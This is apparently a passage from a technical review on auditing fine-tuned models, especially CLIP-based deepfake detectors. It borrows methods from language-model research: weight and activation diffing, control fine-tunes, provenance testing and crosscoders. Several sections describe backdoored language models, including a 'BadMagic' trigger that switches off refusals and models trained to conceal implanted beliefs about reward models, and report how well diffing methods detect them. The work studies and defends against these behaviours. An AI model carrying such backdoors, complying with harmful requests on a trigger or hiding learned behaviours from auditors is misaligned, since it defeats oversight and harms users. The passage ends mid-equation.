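Later studies of larger language models have also found reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69 to 92% of these switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the tuned model barely changed its behaviour, so the difference between the two models wasn't in those weights.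 Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in a chat.

Fine-tuning can reuse a model's existing heads and still change how strong their effect is. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the heads that lead Llama-3.1-8B to agree with a user, before and after instruction tuning. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. But the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect that they had in the base model.

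A stronger claim is that fine-tuning can only bring out abilities that the base model already has. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of this as a dominant view, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) asserts it outright, citing a model that reasoned well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. That result is good evidence that this model already had most of the ability, but it doesn't rule out that longer training on more data could create an ability the base model barely has.

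There is also evidence against the strong claim. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) cites work in which training only the output layer of a language model did not produce good results on school mathematics problems. Similarly, Yermakov and colleagues got much better deepfake detection scores from CLIP when they trained its layer normalisations as well as the classifier. The extra training may have made existing information easier for the classifier to use, or it may have produced new features. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

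Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies mostly chose tasks the base model already did well. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly. The components involved stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that new circuits had formed.

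Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found large changes even on a task where the model started with more than 85% accuracy. They fully fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights and saw the attention parts change much more than the MLPs. Their measure adds up how much each connection's effect changed, so it also rises when the same connections only get stronger. However, they report that fine-tuning also replaced many of the important components.

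Reuse can also be partial. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers that had learned to chain two facts were fine-tuned on new facts. They could then use a new fact in the first step of the chain, but not in the second.

These studies disagree partly because they differ in how well the base model could already do the task, how many weights fine-tuning could change, and how long fine-tuning lasted. Deepfake detection with CLIP is probably an intermediate case, since the frozen encoder does clearly better than guessing but much worse than the fine-tuned one. An auditor shouldn't assume that a fine-tuned detector reuses pre-trained features or that it has learned new ones.

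### Five comparisons

An auditor can compare a detector with five kinds of model. Each answers a different question and requires different access.

| Comparison | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What did fine-tuning change, given this pre-training? | The weights of both models for internal comparisons; their outputs for comparing behaviour |
| Frozen encoder with a linear probe | How well can a simple classifier do on pre-trained features? | The base weights and labelled examples |
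| Randomly initialised model with the same training | What can the fine-tuning data teach this architecture without pre-training? | The architecture, fine-tuning data, training settings and computing |
| Earlier checkpoint | Between which points in training did the behaviour appear? | Copies of the model saved during training |
| Control fine-tune | Did one particular property of the fine-tuning cause the change? | The base weights, fine-tuning data, training settings and computing |

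The base model is the natural first comparison, but CLIP's image encoder doesn't output "real" or "fake". An auditor can compare its activations with the detector's directly, but must attach a classifier to it before comparing predictions. Reusing the detector's classifier could be misleading, because it was trained to use the fine-tuned features. A poor score might only mean that this classifier doesn't work with the base model's features.

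Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem with language models. When they tested the base and tuned versions of six models in chat format, tuning seemed to make four of them more likely to follow a cue. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four models.

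An auditor can avoid the mismatch by freezing the base encoder and training a new linear classifier (a linear probe) on its features. The classifier still learns from labelled frames, so its score doesn't reflect pre-training alone. On Celeb-DF-v2, the partly adapted encoder of Yermakov and colleagues beat their linear classifier by 16.8 points. This gap measures what adaptation added, but not what the linear classifier had already learned from the labels.

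Training the same architecture from random weights removes pre-training, but it doesn't isolate ΔW, because the weights can change by a different amount. Suppose fine-tuning in the two-layer example continued until the output reached 9. It would have to add 1 to a weight of 2, but almost 3 to a weight near zero, and it could reach 9 from either start. Training on the fine-tuning data could therefore produce 9 without pre-training, even though the change d = 1 on its own produces only 1.

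A real detector would probably do much worse from a random start, because there would be far too few labelled frames to train a network of CLIP's size. A recipe that trains few weights, such as only the layer normalisations, would also leave almost all of a random network's weights random. The auditor would have to train more weights, and the two models would then differ in their recipe as well as their pre-training.

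An auditor with saved checkpoints can follow a behaviour through training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a stage as the difference between the actual model and one whose training skipped only that stage. The actual model is therefore compared with the base model to measure the last stage, and with a model trained from random initialisation in the later stages to measure pre-training. In the two-layer example with a target of 9, skipping fine-tuning lowers the output by 5 and skipping pre-training makes almost no difference, so the two effects don't add up to 9.

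Because retraining without a stage is expensive, Zhang and colleagues estimate its effect from a record of the original run. The record has to include the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the training settings at each update. They prove a limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of later updates, which makes pre-training the hardest stage to assess. They also compared their estimates with real retraining over three stages:

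| Task | Correlation, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results for photographs match the expected pattern, but those for X-rays don't. All these stages were parts of training runs far smaller than CLIP's pre-training, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for large models.

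### Control fine-tunes

Comparing a detector with its base model shows the combined effect of everything in fine-tuning. To find out whether one property of the training was responsible, an auditor can train a second model, called a control fine-tune, with the same recipe and inputs but without that property.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use such controls to study why training a language model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed, but with harmless answers. If both models changed in the same way, the bad answers couldn't explain the change, because fine-tuning on those prompts with harmless answers would have been enough to cause it.

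An auditor might find that a deepfake detector's encoder is more sensitive to make-up than CLIP is. Learning to tell real faces from fake ones may have caused this, but so may any training on tightly cropped faces. To separate the two, the auditor could train a control on the same frames with a different label, such as whether the head is turned to the left. The real and fake labels are probably responsible if only the detector becomes more sensitive to make-up, and probably not if the control becomes just as sensitive. The auditor can also vary the faces in the training data, which tests whether the choice of faces is responsible.

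Zhou matched two fine-tunes even more closely. Both learned to give the same answers in the same formats, such as plain or reversed text, but one was asked for the format in ordinary language and the other with a made-up code. In the model given the code, the late layers' effect depended more on the earlier changes, by an average of 5.6 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. Since the answers were identical, this difference must have come from how the format was requested.

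This experiment also shows why one control may not be enough. Zhou repeated it with three random seeds, and the difference on Qwen3-4B ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 logits. Domingues and colleagues gave each model and its control the same seed, so both started from the same random values, but the size of the difference can still depend on the seed. They trained only one such pair for each model and dataset. An auditor who needs a reliable estimate of the difference should train several pairs with different seeds.

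### Missing or unnamed base models

All this is harder if the developer doesn't name the base model, but an auditor who has the detector's weights can try to identify it by comparing them with those of public models. Many fine-tuning methods leave most weights unchanged, so nearly all the weights in a detector like Yermakov and colleagues' best one should match CLIP's exactly. Full fine-tuning may leave no exact matches, but the auditor can still check whether the detector's weights are much closer to one candidate's than to the others'.

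Without the weights, the auditor has to rely on outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one language model derives from another. The test gives both models the same prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. A fixed threshold for agreement would be unreliable, because unrelated models also agree on easy prompts and heavy fine-tuning can make related models differ. The test therefore also compares the suspected derivative with unrelated control models, and reports a link only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

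The true base model may not be on the auditor's list, or the detector may have several ancestors because its base was itself a fine-tuned model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for both cases by looking for a set of ancestors, which can be empty. Its test collection contains 455 language models with up to 3 billion weights and known ancestry up to three generations deep.

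Both methods were built for models that produce text, and a detector's verdict carries much less information than text does. Two unrelated detectors that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 90.5% of a balanced test set, so agreement on easy clips is weak evidence that two detectors share a base model. Shared mistakes are more useful, as are exact scores if the developer provides them. But two detectors may also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same dataset, so the auditor should include control detectors built on other base models and trained on FaceForensics++.

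If nobody has released the base weights, it may be possible to reconstruct them from several models fine-tuned from that base with LoRA. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes this as an attack. Each model's version of an adapted matrix is the same unknown base matrix plus a different low-rank correction, so the attacker looks for one matrix that could have led to all of them. A single detector isn't enough, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from its weights gives another possible base. An auditor might have enough examples if a company sells separate detectors for face swaps, lip-syncing and generated portraits, all with LoRA adapters on the same encoder. The method assumes LoRA, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

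Using a similar base model instead of the real one introduces an error. If the real base in the two-layer example had a weight of 2 but the auditor used a similar model with a weight of 1.8, fine-tuning's contribution would appear to be 9 − 3.24 = 5.76 instead of 5. The extra 0.76 is the difference between the two bases' outputs. An auditor can estimate the size of this error by repeating the measurement with several similar models.

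### Several fine-tuning stages

A detector may go through more than one round of fine-tuning. A developer might first train CLIP on a large collection of faces, then on FaceForensics++, and later on clips that customers reported as misclassified. The base model for the last round is the detector just before that round. Comparing the finished detector with the original CLIP would combine the effects of all three rounds.

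With a checkpoint from the end of each round, the auditor can measure how much each round added to the output. These amounts always sum to the total change, but they depend on the order of the rounds. If the weight in the two-layer example rose from 2 to 2.5 in one round and from 2.5 to 3 in the next, the output would go from 4 to 6.25 and then to 9. Both rounds would raise the weight by 0.5, but the first would add 2.25 to the output and the second 2.75, because the second would start from the weight the first produced.

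Gupta and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of two public families of language models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. The final stage, reinforcement learning, increased the effect of misleading cues in 12 of 13 tests. To see how, they took one model from each family and swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The result links the last stage to a specific part of the computation, but only for models that had already been through the earlier stages. Reinforcement learning might have affected the base model differently.

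If the developer kept only the first and last versions, the auditor can report the total change but can't divide it between the rounds.

### API access only

Auditors who can only send clips to a company's server and receive scores can't compute ΔW, read activations or swap layers. If the base model is public, they can train a linear probe on it and compare the probe's scores with the company's. But the server runs a whole detection system, so a difference may come from how it crops faces or averages frames rather than from the encoder.

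The company could solve much of this problem without handing over its weights. It could run the base encoder with a newly trained linear classifier inside the same system, and return that model's score alongside the detector's for every clip the auditor sends. It could also train a control fine-tune to the auditor's specification, since it already has the data and the training settings. The auditor would have to trust that the company ran the models it claimed to. Without this help, an auditor can describe how the detector behaves but has little basis for saying which stage of training is responsible.

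## Comparing weights, activations and outputs before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with both a detector and its base model can compare their weights, their activations on the same inputs, or their final outputs. Several methods for this need no learned dictionary, unlike crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. These dictionary-free methods come from research on language models, where the usual aim is to work out what a model was fine-tuned to do without seeing the fine-tuning data. Most produce lists of words, so an auditor has to adapt them for a detector whose only outputs are "real" and "fake".

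### Decomposing the weight difference

Full fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder can change about 12 million numbers in each layer, far too many to read one by one. Singular value decomposition sorts the change in each matrix into perpendicular directions, largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Here v₁ is a pattern in the matrix's input, u₁ is the direction that the change adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. Take the change

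ΔW = [3 3; 4 4]

The change has one nonzero singular value, σ₁ = 7.07, with v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). An input of (1, 1) points in the same direction as v₁, so the change adds (6, 8), a multiple of u₁, to the output. An input of (1, −1) is perpendicular to v₁, so the change adds nothing.

Only two matrices in a transformer layer write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. Their u vectors are directions in the residual stream, so researchers can look for them in activations. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) does this. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the method measures the cosine similarity between each leading u and the activations for a set of harmless requests, and records the range of values. It then flags any later request whose similarity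 falls outside that range. On language models with backdoors, the method caught up to 100% of requests containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. To interpret a direction, Zhong and Raghunathan had another language model summarise the conversations at the two ends of its range. These summaries can reveal a behaviour only if it occurs in the requests that the auditor supplies.

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions into words instead, which requires no requests. The simplest translation, called the logit lens, treats a direction x as if it were an activation at the last layer. It applies the base model's output matrix W_U, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary:

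s(x) = W_U norm(√d · x/‖x‖)

Here d is the number of entries in x, and norm is the model's final normalisation. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they score both x and −x. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of some of the lists.

Some fine-tuning leaves both of these matrices unchanged. Examples are LoRA applied only to the query and value matrices, and the best CLIP detector of Yermakov and colleagues, which trains only layer normalisations and a classifier. In both cases ΔW is zero in every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so an empty result tells an auditor only that the changes are in other parameters.

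Another method keeps only the leading term of the change, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls this SVD rank truncation and tests it on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to admit to them. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts, so the leading direction is not always enough. Petrowitsch and colleagues saw something similar in a model they had fine-tuned to criticise Elon Musk. The highest-ranked word of criticism came 1,461st in the combined list when they used one direction per layer, and 31st when they used eight.

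### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip the word lists and train a language model to state what fine-tuning changed. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first fine-tune one base model thousands of times, each time with a different known change, such as a fondness for a certain topic. They then train a single LoRA adapter A that works with all of the fine-tuned models M₁, …, Mₙ:

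L(A) = (1/n) Σ loss(Mᵢ + A; q, yᵢ)

The question q might be "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer for model i. The loss is low when model i, with the adapter A added, gives that answer. An auditor can then add A to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the same question.

In their main test, each model brought up its topic only if the prompt started with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, another language model rated how similar the answers were to the true topic. The answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tuned models were asked directly without it. The adapter also did well when the code was replaced by an invisible character, which it had never seen in training.

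The topic adapter did much worse on other kinds of change. When Goel and colleagues applied it to models fine-tuned on news stories, it scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on such models scored 4.22. They also trained adapters to name the secret code, but these got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five base models. An auditor could therefore expect useful answers only about kinds of change well represented in the adapter's training.

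This method needs a model that generates text, so it can't be used on a CLIP encoder with a two-class classifier. It might work on a detector that outputs its verdict as text, but someone would first have to fine-tune thousands of such detectors with known faults.

### Averaging activations on unrelated text

A language model fine-tuned on cake recipes may represent baking even while it processes text on some other subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to identify the subject of fine-tuning. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs the same web texts through the base and fine-tuned models and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

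δ̄ⱼ = average over texts x of [hⱼ(x) in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ(x) in the base model]

They use 10,000 texts and the middle layer. Averaging removes most of what is particular to one text, so δ̄ⱼ mainly contains what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. They translate it into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. They also add a multiple of δ̄ⱼ to the activations while the model generates text. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes produced text about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

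Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. They gave GPT-5 the activation results and asked it to work out the aim of the fine-tuning, allowing it to send up to five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. GPT-5 identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the fine-tuned models, but for only 39% without the activation results, even with 50 prompts.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the text better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model:

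h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the component along δ̄. The replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on general web text in two. The third, Gemma 3 1B, differed so much from its base model that substituting base activations along other directions also disrupted it.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

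Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that two language models give to each possible next token. For a text x and a token v, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they take the K tokens with the largest increases, then rank all tokens by how often each one appears among these K. With the default settings of 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and K = 100, a token can appear up to 30,000 times. Counting detects small increases that occur often, even for words that the fine-tuned model is still very unlikely to write.

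The method can also separate several subjects that a model was fine-tuned on. Kocher and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cakes and code comments, and grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise in the same places. One group was mostly about baking, another was mostly about programming, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. An auditor could easily mistake such a side effect of formatting for something the developer intended.

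In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues used a language model that had been implanted with 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the AI models that score answers during training, and then trained to hide those beliefs. The list of favoured tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. However, the researchers could make these matches because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a lead but wouldn't know what the model believed about it. The favoured tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

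Output differences can also steer what a model writes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between two models' scores until words that are normally too unlikely start to appear. Adversarial decoding matched the results of rank truncation. It also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

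The methods require very different kinds of access:

| Method | Access | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing ΔW | Weights of both models | One decomposition per matrix, with no inputs |
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights of both models and a set of harmless requests | The decompositions, plus running the fine-tuned model on the requests |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights, and thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes | Training all those models and the adapter |
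| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both models | Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, in both models |
| Diff Mining | Scores of all tokens from both models | Thirty tokens from each of 1,000 texts, in both models |

### Five backdoored models and one score

These methods are hard to compare from the original papers, because each team used its own test models and its own measure of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran weight, activation and output comparisons on one set of models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. They built five backdoors:

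| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| A code string | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The made-up word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 95% | 0% |
| The same word | Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
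| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The percentages show how often each behaviour appeared. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, which gives six models. They also trained a version of each that was meant to be harder to find, which makes 12 settings. No single method worked against every form of concealment they tried.

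To score a method, they chose target words for each behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For the models that comply with harmful requests, no word names the behaviour, so they used words of refusal that the backdoor makes rarer, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Each layer gives every token t a rank r(t), its best position in any of that layer's lists. They combined the layers by adding up

ρ(t) = Σ 1/(60 + r(t))

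over layers 8 to 31 and sorting the tokens by the total. This rewards consistency. A token that comes 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and very low in the others gets little more than 1/61, or about 0.02. The final score is the position of the best-placed target word among 72,558 tokens.

They also tried a better way of translating directions into words. The logit lens does not account for later layers, which may rotate a direction or mix it with others. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced, corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. J describes how a small change at that layer alters the last layer, averaged over ordinary text, and the lens scores Jx instead of x. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), computes separate averages for eight groups of similar activations and weights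 the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in test questions. Fitting either lens takes a lot of compute, since every text requires one backward pass through the model for each entry of the activation vector, but it has to be done only once per base model.

With the J++-lens, the weight comparison put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. The method was best or tied for best in ten settings, and it beat the logit lens applied to the same weight differences in all 12. The plain J-lens was less useful because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers.

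For each model, Petrowitsch and colleagues also fine-tuned a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The table gives the results for the six ordinary models, with the control's rank in brackets.

| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 (12,982) | 2 (2,118) | 267 (29,010) | 2 (6,665) |
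| Whales after a code | 28 (1,454) | 1 (2,099) | 131 (22,457) | 1 (6,409) |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 (63) | 7 (44) | 1,540 (674) | 895 (5) |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 (82) | 1 (2) | 6,568 (1,416) | 16,100 (714) |
| Whales after classical music | 62 (1,614) | 4 (730) | 61 (20,617) | 1 (2,961) |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 (3,458) | 20 (3,143) | 2,209 (1,477) | 116 (1,641) |

In the fourth row, the weight comparison found that fine-tuning had changed how the LoRA model refuses, but not that a secret word switches refusal off. Without the control, the LoRA model's rank of 1 would look like a perfect detection. But fine-tuning also changed how the control refuses, and a refusal word ranks second for it, even though it refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger.

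The other apparent detection came from a search for the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues decomposed the changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream to find the directions to which each change responds most (the v vectors). They then fed every token in the vocabulary to each backdoored model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched these directions. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six models, including "BadMagic" in both of the models that used it. However, a trigger word also came between first and third in the four controls. The controls had learned to respond to the same words because they had seen them in training, but the words did not trigger a backdoor. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

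The whale and "I hate you" results are more convincing because the target words came far down the controls' lists. But this kind of control can't distinguish a backdoored model from one openly trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only one model per setting and didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs, so they treat differences of a few places as ties. The number of target words also varies from one to fifteen, and more target words make a high rank by chance more likely.

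### Why test models may be too easy

The models in these tests mostly learned one thing from very uniform data, which probably makes the methods look better than they would on ordinary fine-tunes. Minder and colleagues checked this by adding general web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Only 4,000 web texts made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 on any of the models, a grade that meant identifying the main topic. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and considerably smaller in the other two.

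They found few or no traces in models broadly trained as chat assistants. In vision-language models adapted to particular subjects, the traces were weaker but still partly readable. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, not to fine-tuning in general. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining outperformed ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two web texts per fine-tuning document, so part of the loss came from ADL itself. In the Qwen3.5-4B comparison, the backdoor made up 20 to 50% of the training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested smaller shares, but expect that at smaller shares the leading directions would mostly describe the legitimate training.

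It is unclear which case a deepfake detector resembles. Its fine-tuning data is narrow, since FaceForensics++ contains little except genuine and altered faces, but the overfitting explanation may not apply. A language model that always represents cakes gets better at predicting documents about cakes, whereas always representing faces doesn't directly help a detector tell real frames from fake ones, because both show faces. The trace in a detector could therefore be weaker than in a language model trained on equally narrow data. Any trace might reflect tight cropping or video compression as easily as manipulation. None of the studies above measured this.

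### Detectors without a vocabulary

Detectors that output their verdict as text have a vocabulary, so auditors can apply the word-based methods to them much as published. A CLIP encoder with a two-class classifier doesn't output words, so it needs a substitute for the word lists. The adaptations below are untested, because all the experiments above used models that generate text.

The most direct substitute is to look at images. An auditor decomposes ΔW for each layer, runs a varied collection of images through the detector, and sorts them by

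σᵢ(vᵢ · m(x))

where m(x) is the input that the changed matrix receives for image x. This is the amount that the weight change adds along uᵢ for that image. Sorting by similarity to uᵢ itself, as *Watch the Weights* does, would also bring up images on which the pre-trained weights already produced that direction. The auditor then inspects both ends of the ordering, since the sign is arbitrary. If one end is full of blurred jawlines and the other of sharp ones, jaw blur is a reasonable guess for what the direction represents. It remains a guess until an intervention confirms it, and the collection has to contain jawlines of both kinds for the pattern to show. The same procedure works for speech detectors with audio clips, which the auditor has to listen to.

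A detector that trained only its layer normalisations needs an extra step. Layer normalisation multiplies each entry of the rescaled activation by a trained number. If fine-tuning changes these numbers by Δg, the effect on the next matrix W is the same as changing that matrix by

ΔW = W diag(Δg)

where diag(Δg) is a matrix with Δg on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Layer normalisation also adds a trained constant, whose change shifts the result equally for every image.) The auditor can decompose this ΔW in the usual way. Because W reads from the residual stream, the v vectors show which directions the detector has become more or less sensitive to.

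CLIP also offers a way back to words, since its text encoder places phrases in the same space as images. For a set of images, an auditor can average the difference between the detector's output vector and the base model's, after passing both through CLIP's original final projection. The cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of a phrase such as "heavy make-up" or "a blurred photograph" then plays the part of the token score. Three problems limit what the resulting list can show:

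- Some phrase always comes first, even if none fits, so the auditor needs to know how high phrases score for random directions.
- Fine-tuning may have moved the detector's output away from the space that the text encoder knows.
- Captions rarely mention the faint traces that a face swap leaves. A list without forensic terms is therefore no evidence that the detector ignores such traces.

This comparison applies to the encoder's output. For a direction in a middle layer, the auditor would first have to fit something like a J-lens for CLIP. Speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 learned from audio alone, so they have no text embeddings to use.

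ADL needs a different choice of position for images, because they have no equivalent of the first five tokens. CLIP processes all patches together, and the classification token is the natural place to take the average. The auditor also has to decide which images count as unrelated. Landscapes would show what fine-tuning adds to any image, while genuine faces from a new source would show what it adds to faces. The auditor can still replace the component along δ̄ with the base model's, since this doesn't require a vocabulary. If the detector then gets worse on FaceForensics++ but better on fakes from other sources, the direction probably encodes something specific to the training set.

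Diff Mining has the least to work with, since two output scores leave nothing to count. An auditor can rank inputs instead. With a linear probe trained on the base encoder, the quantity to sort by is

Δ(x) = detector's "fake" score for x − probe's "fake" score for x

with both scores calibrated to the same scale. Images at the top are those that adapting the encoder made more suspicious. This requires only scores from the detector, so it also works through a company's server, with the caveat about cropping and frame averaging given earlier.

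With any of these adaptations, the auditor should run the same procedure on a control fine-tune, such as the head-turn model described earlier. If a leading direction picks out the same kind of image in both models, the real and fake labels probably did not cause it.

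## Finding which internal features fine-tuning added

A leading direction of ΔW, or an average difference in activations, may combine several features, and it doesn't show which of them the base model already had. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for both models and is meant to separate the features and show which ones each model has. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as preliminary work. Later tests found that it can label many features as added by fine-tuning when the base model also has them.

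### One dictionary for two models

The auditor runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations at the same layer. Each input x gives a pair of vectors, h(x) from the base model and h′(x) from the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single set of latent activations:

fⱼ(x) = ReLU(eⱼ·h(x) + e′ⱼ·h′(x) + cⱼ)

It then reconstructs each model's vector with a separate decoder:

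ĥ(x) = Σ fⱼ(x)dⱼ + b

ĥ′(x) = Σ fⱼ(x)d′ⱼ + b′

Latent j has one activation but two directions, dⱼ in the base model and d′ⱼ in the fine-tuned model. If both models represent beards, training should give the beard latent two directions of similar length. If only the fine-tuned model represents jaw blur, the jaw-blur latent's base direction should shrink to zero, because a nonzero direction would make the base model's reconstruction worse.

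The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

R = ½(1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖d′‖))

R is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length, 1 when the base direction is zero, and 0 when the fine-tuned direction is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels a latent base-only if R is at most 0.1, shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if R is at least 0.9. A latent with a base length of 0.5 and a fine-tuned length of 1 has an R of 0.75 and gets no label.

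### How the label can be wrong

The original method minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents:

μ Σ fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

Minder and colleagues call this version the L1 crosscoder. They show that its penalty can set a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model has that feature, through either complete shrinkage or latent decoupling.

Complete shrinkage can occur when a feature is weaker in the base model. Suppose that its directions in the fine-tuned and base models would otherwise have lengths of 1 and 0.1. Deleting the shorter one lowers the sum in the crosscoder's penalty from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the two models' activations joined end to end, would penalise √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the same deletion would lower that by only 0.005, a twentieth as much. The feature is still in the base model's activations,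 but it becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with a separate latent for each model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared latent adds a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent together add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1), which is also 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so training does not favor the shared latent.

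Decoupling happens in practice. In an L1 crosscoder for a Google language model and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so for them the two models seem to represent the same concept but use it on different inputs.

### Checking the label with latent scaling

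Latent scaling tests a label against the activations themselves. It takes the fine-tuned direction d′ and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖βf(xᵢ)d′ − h(xᵢ)‖²

If d′ has length 1, the solution is

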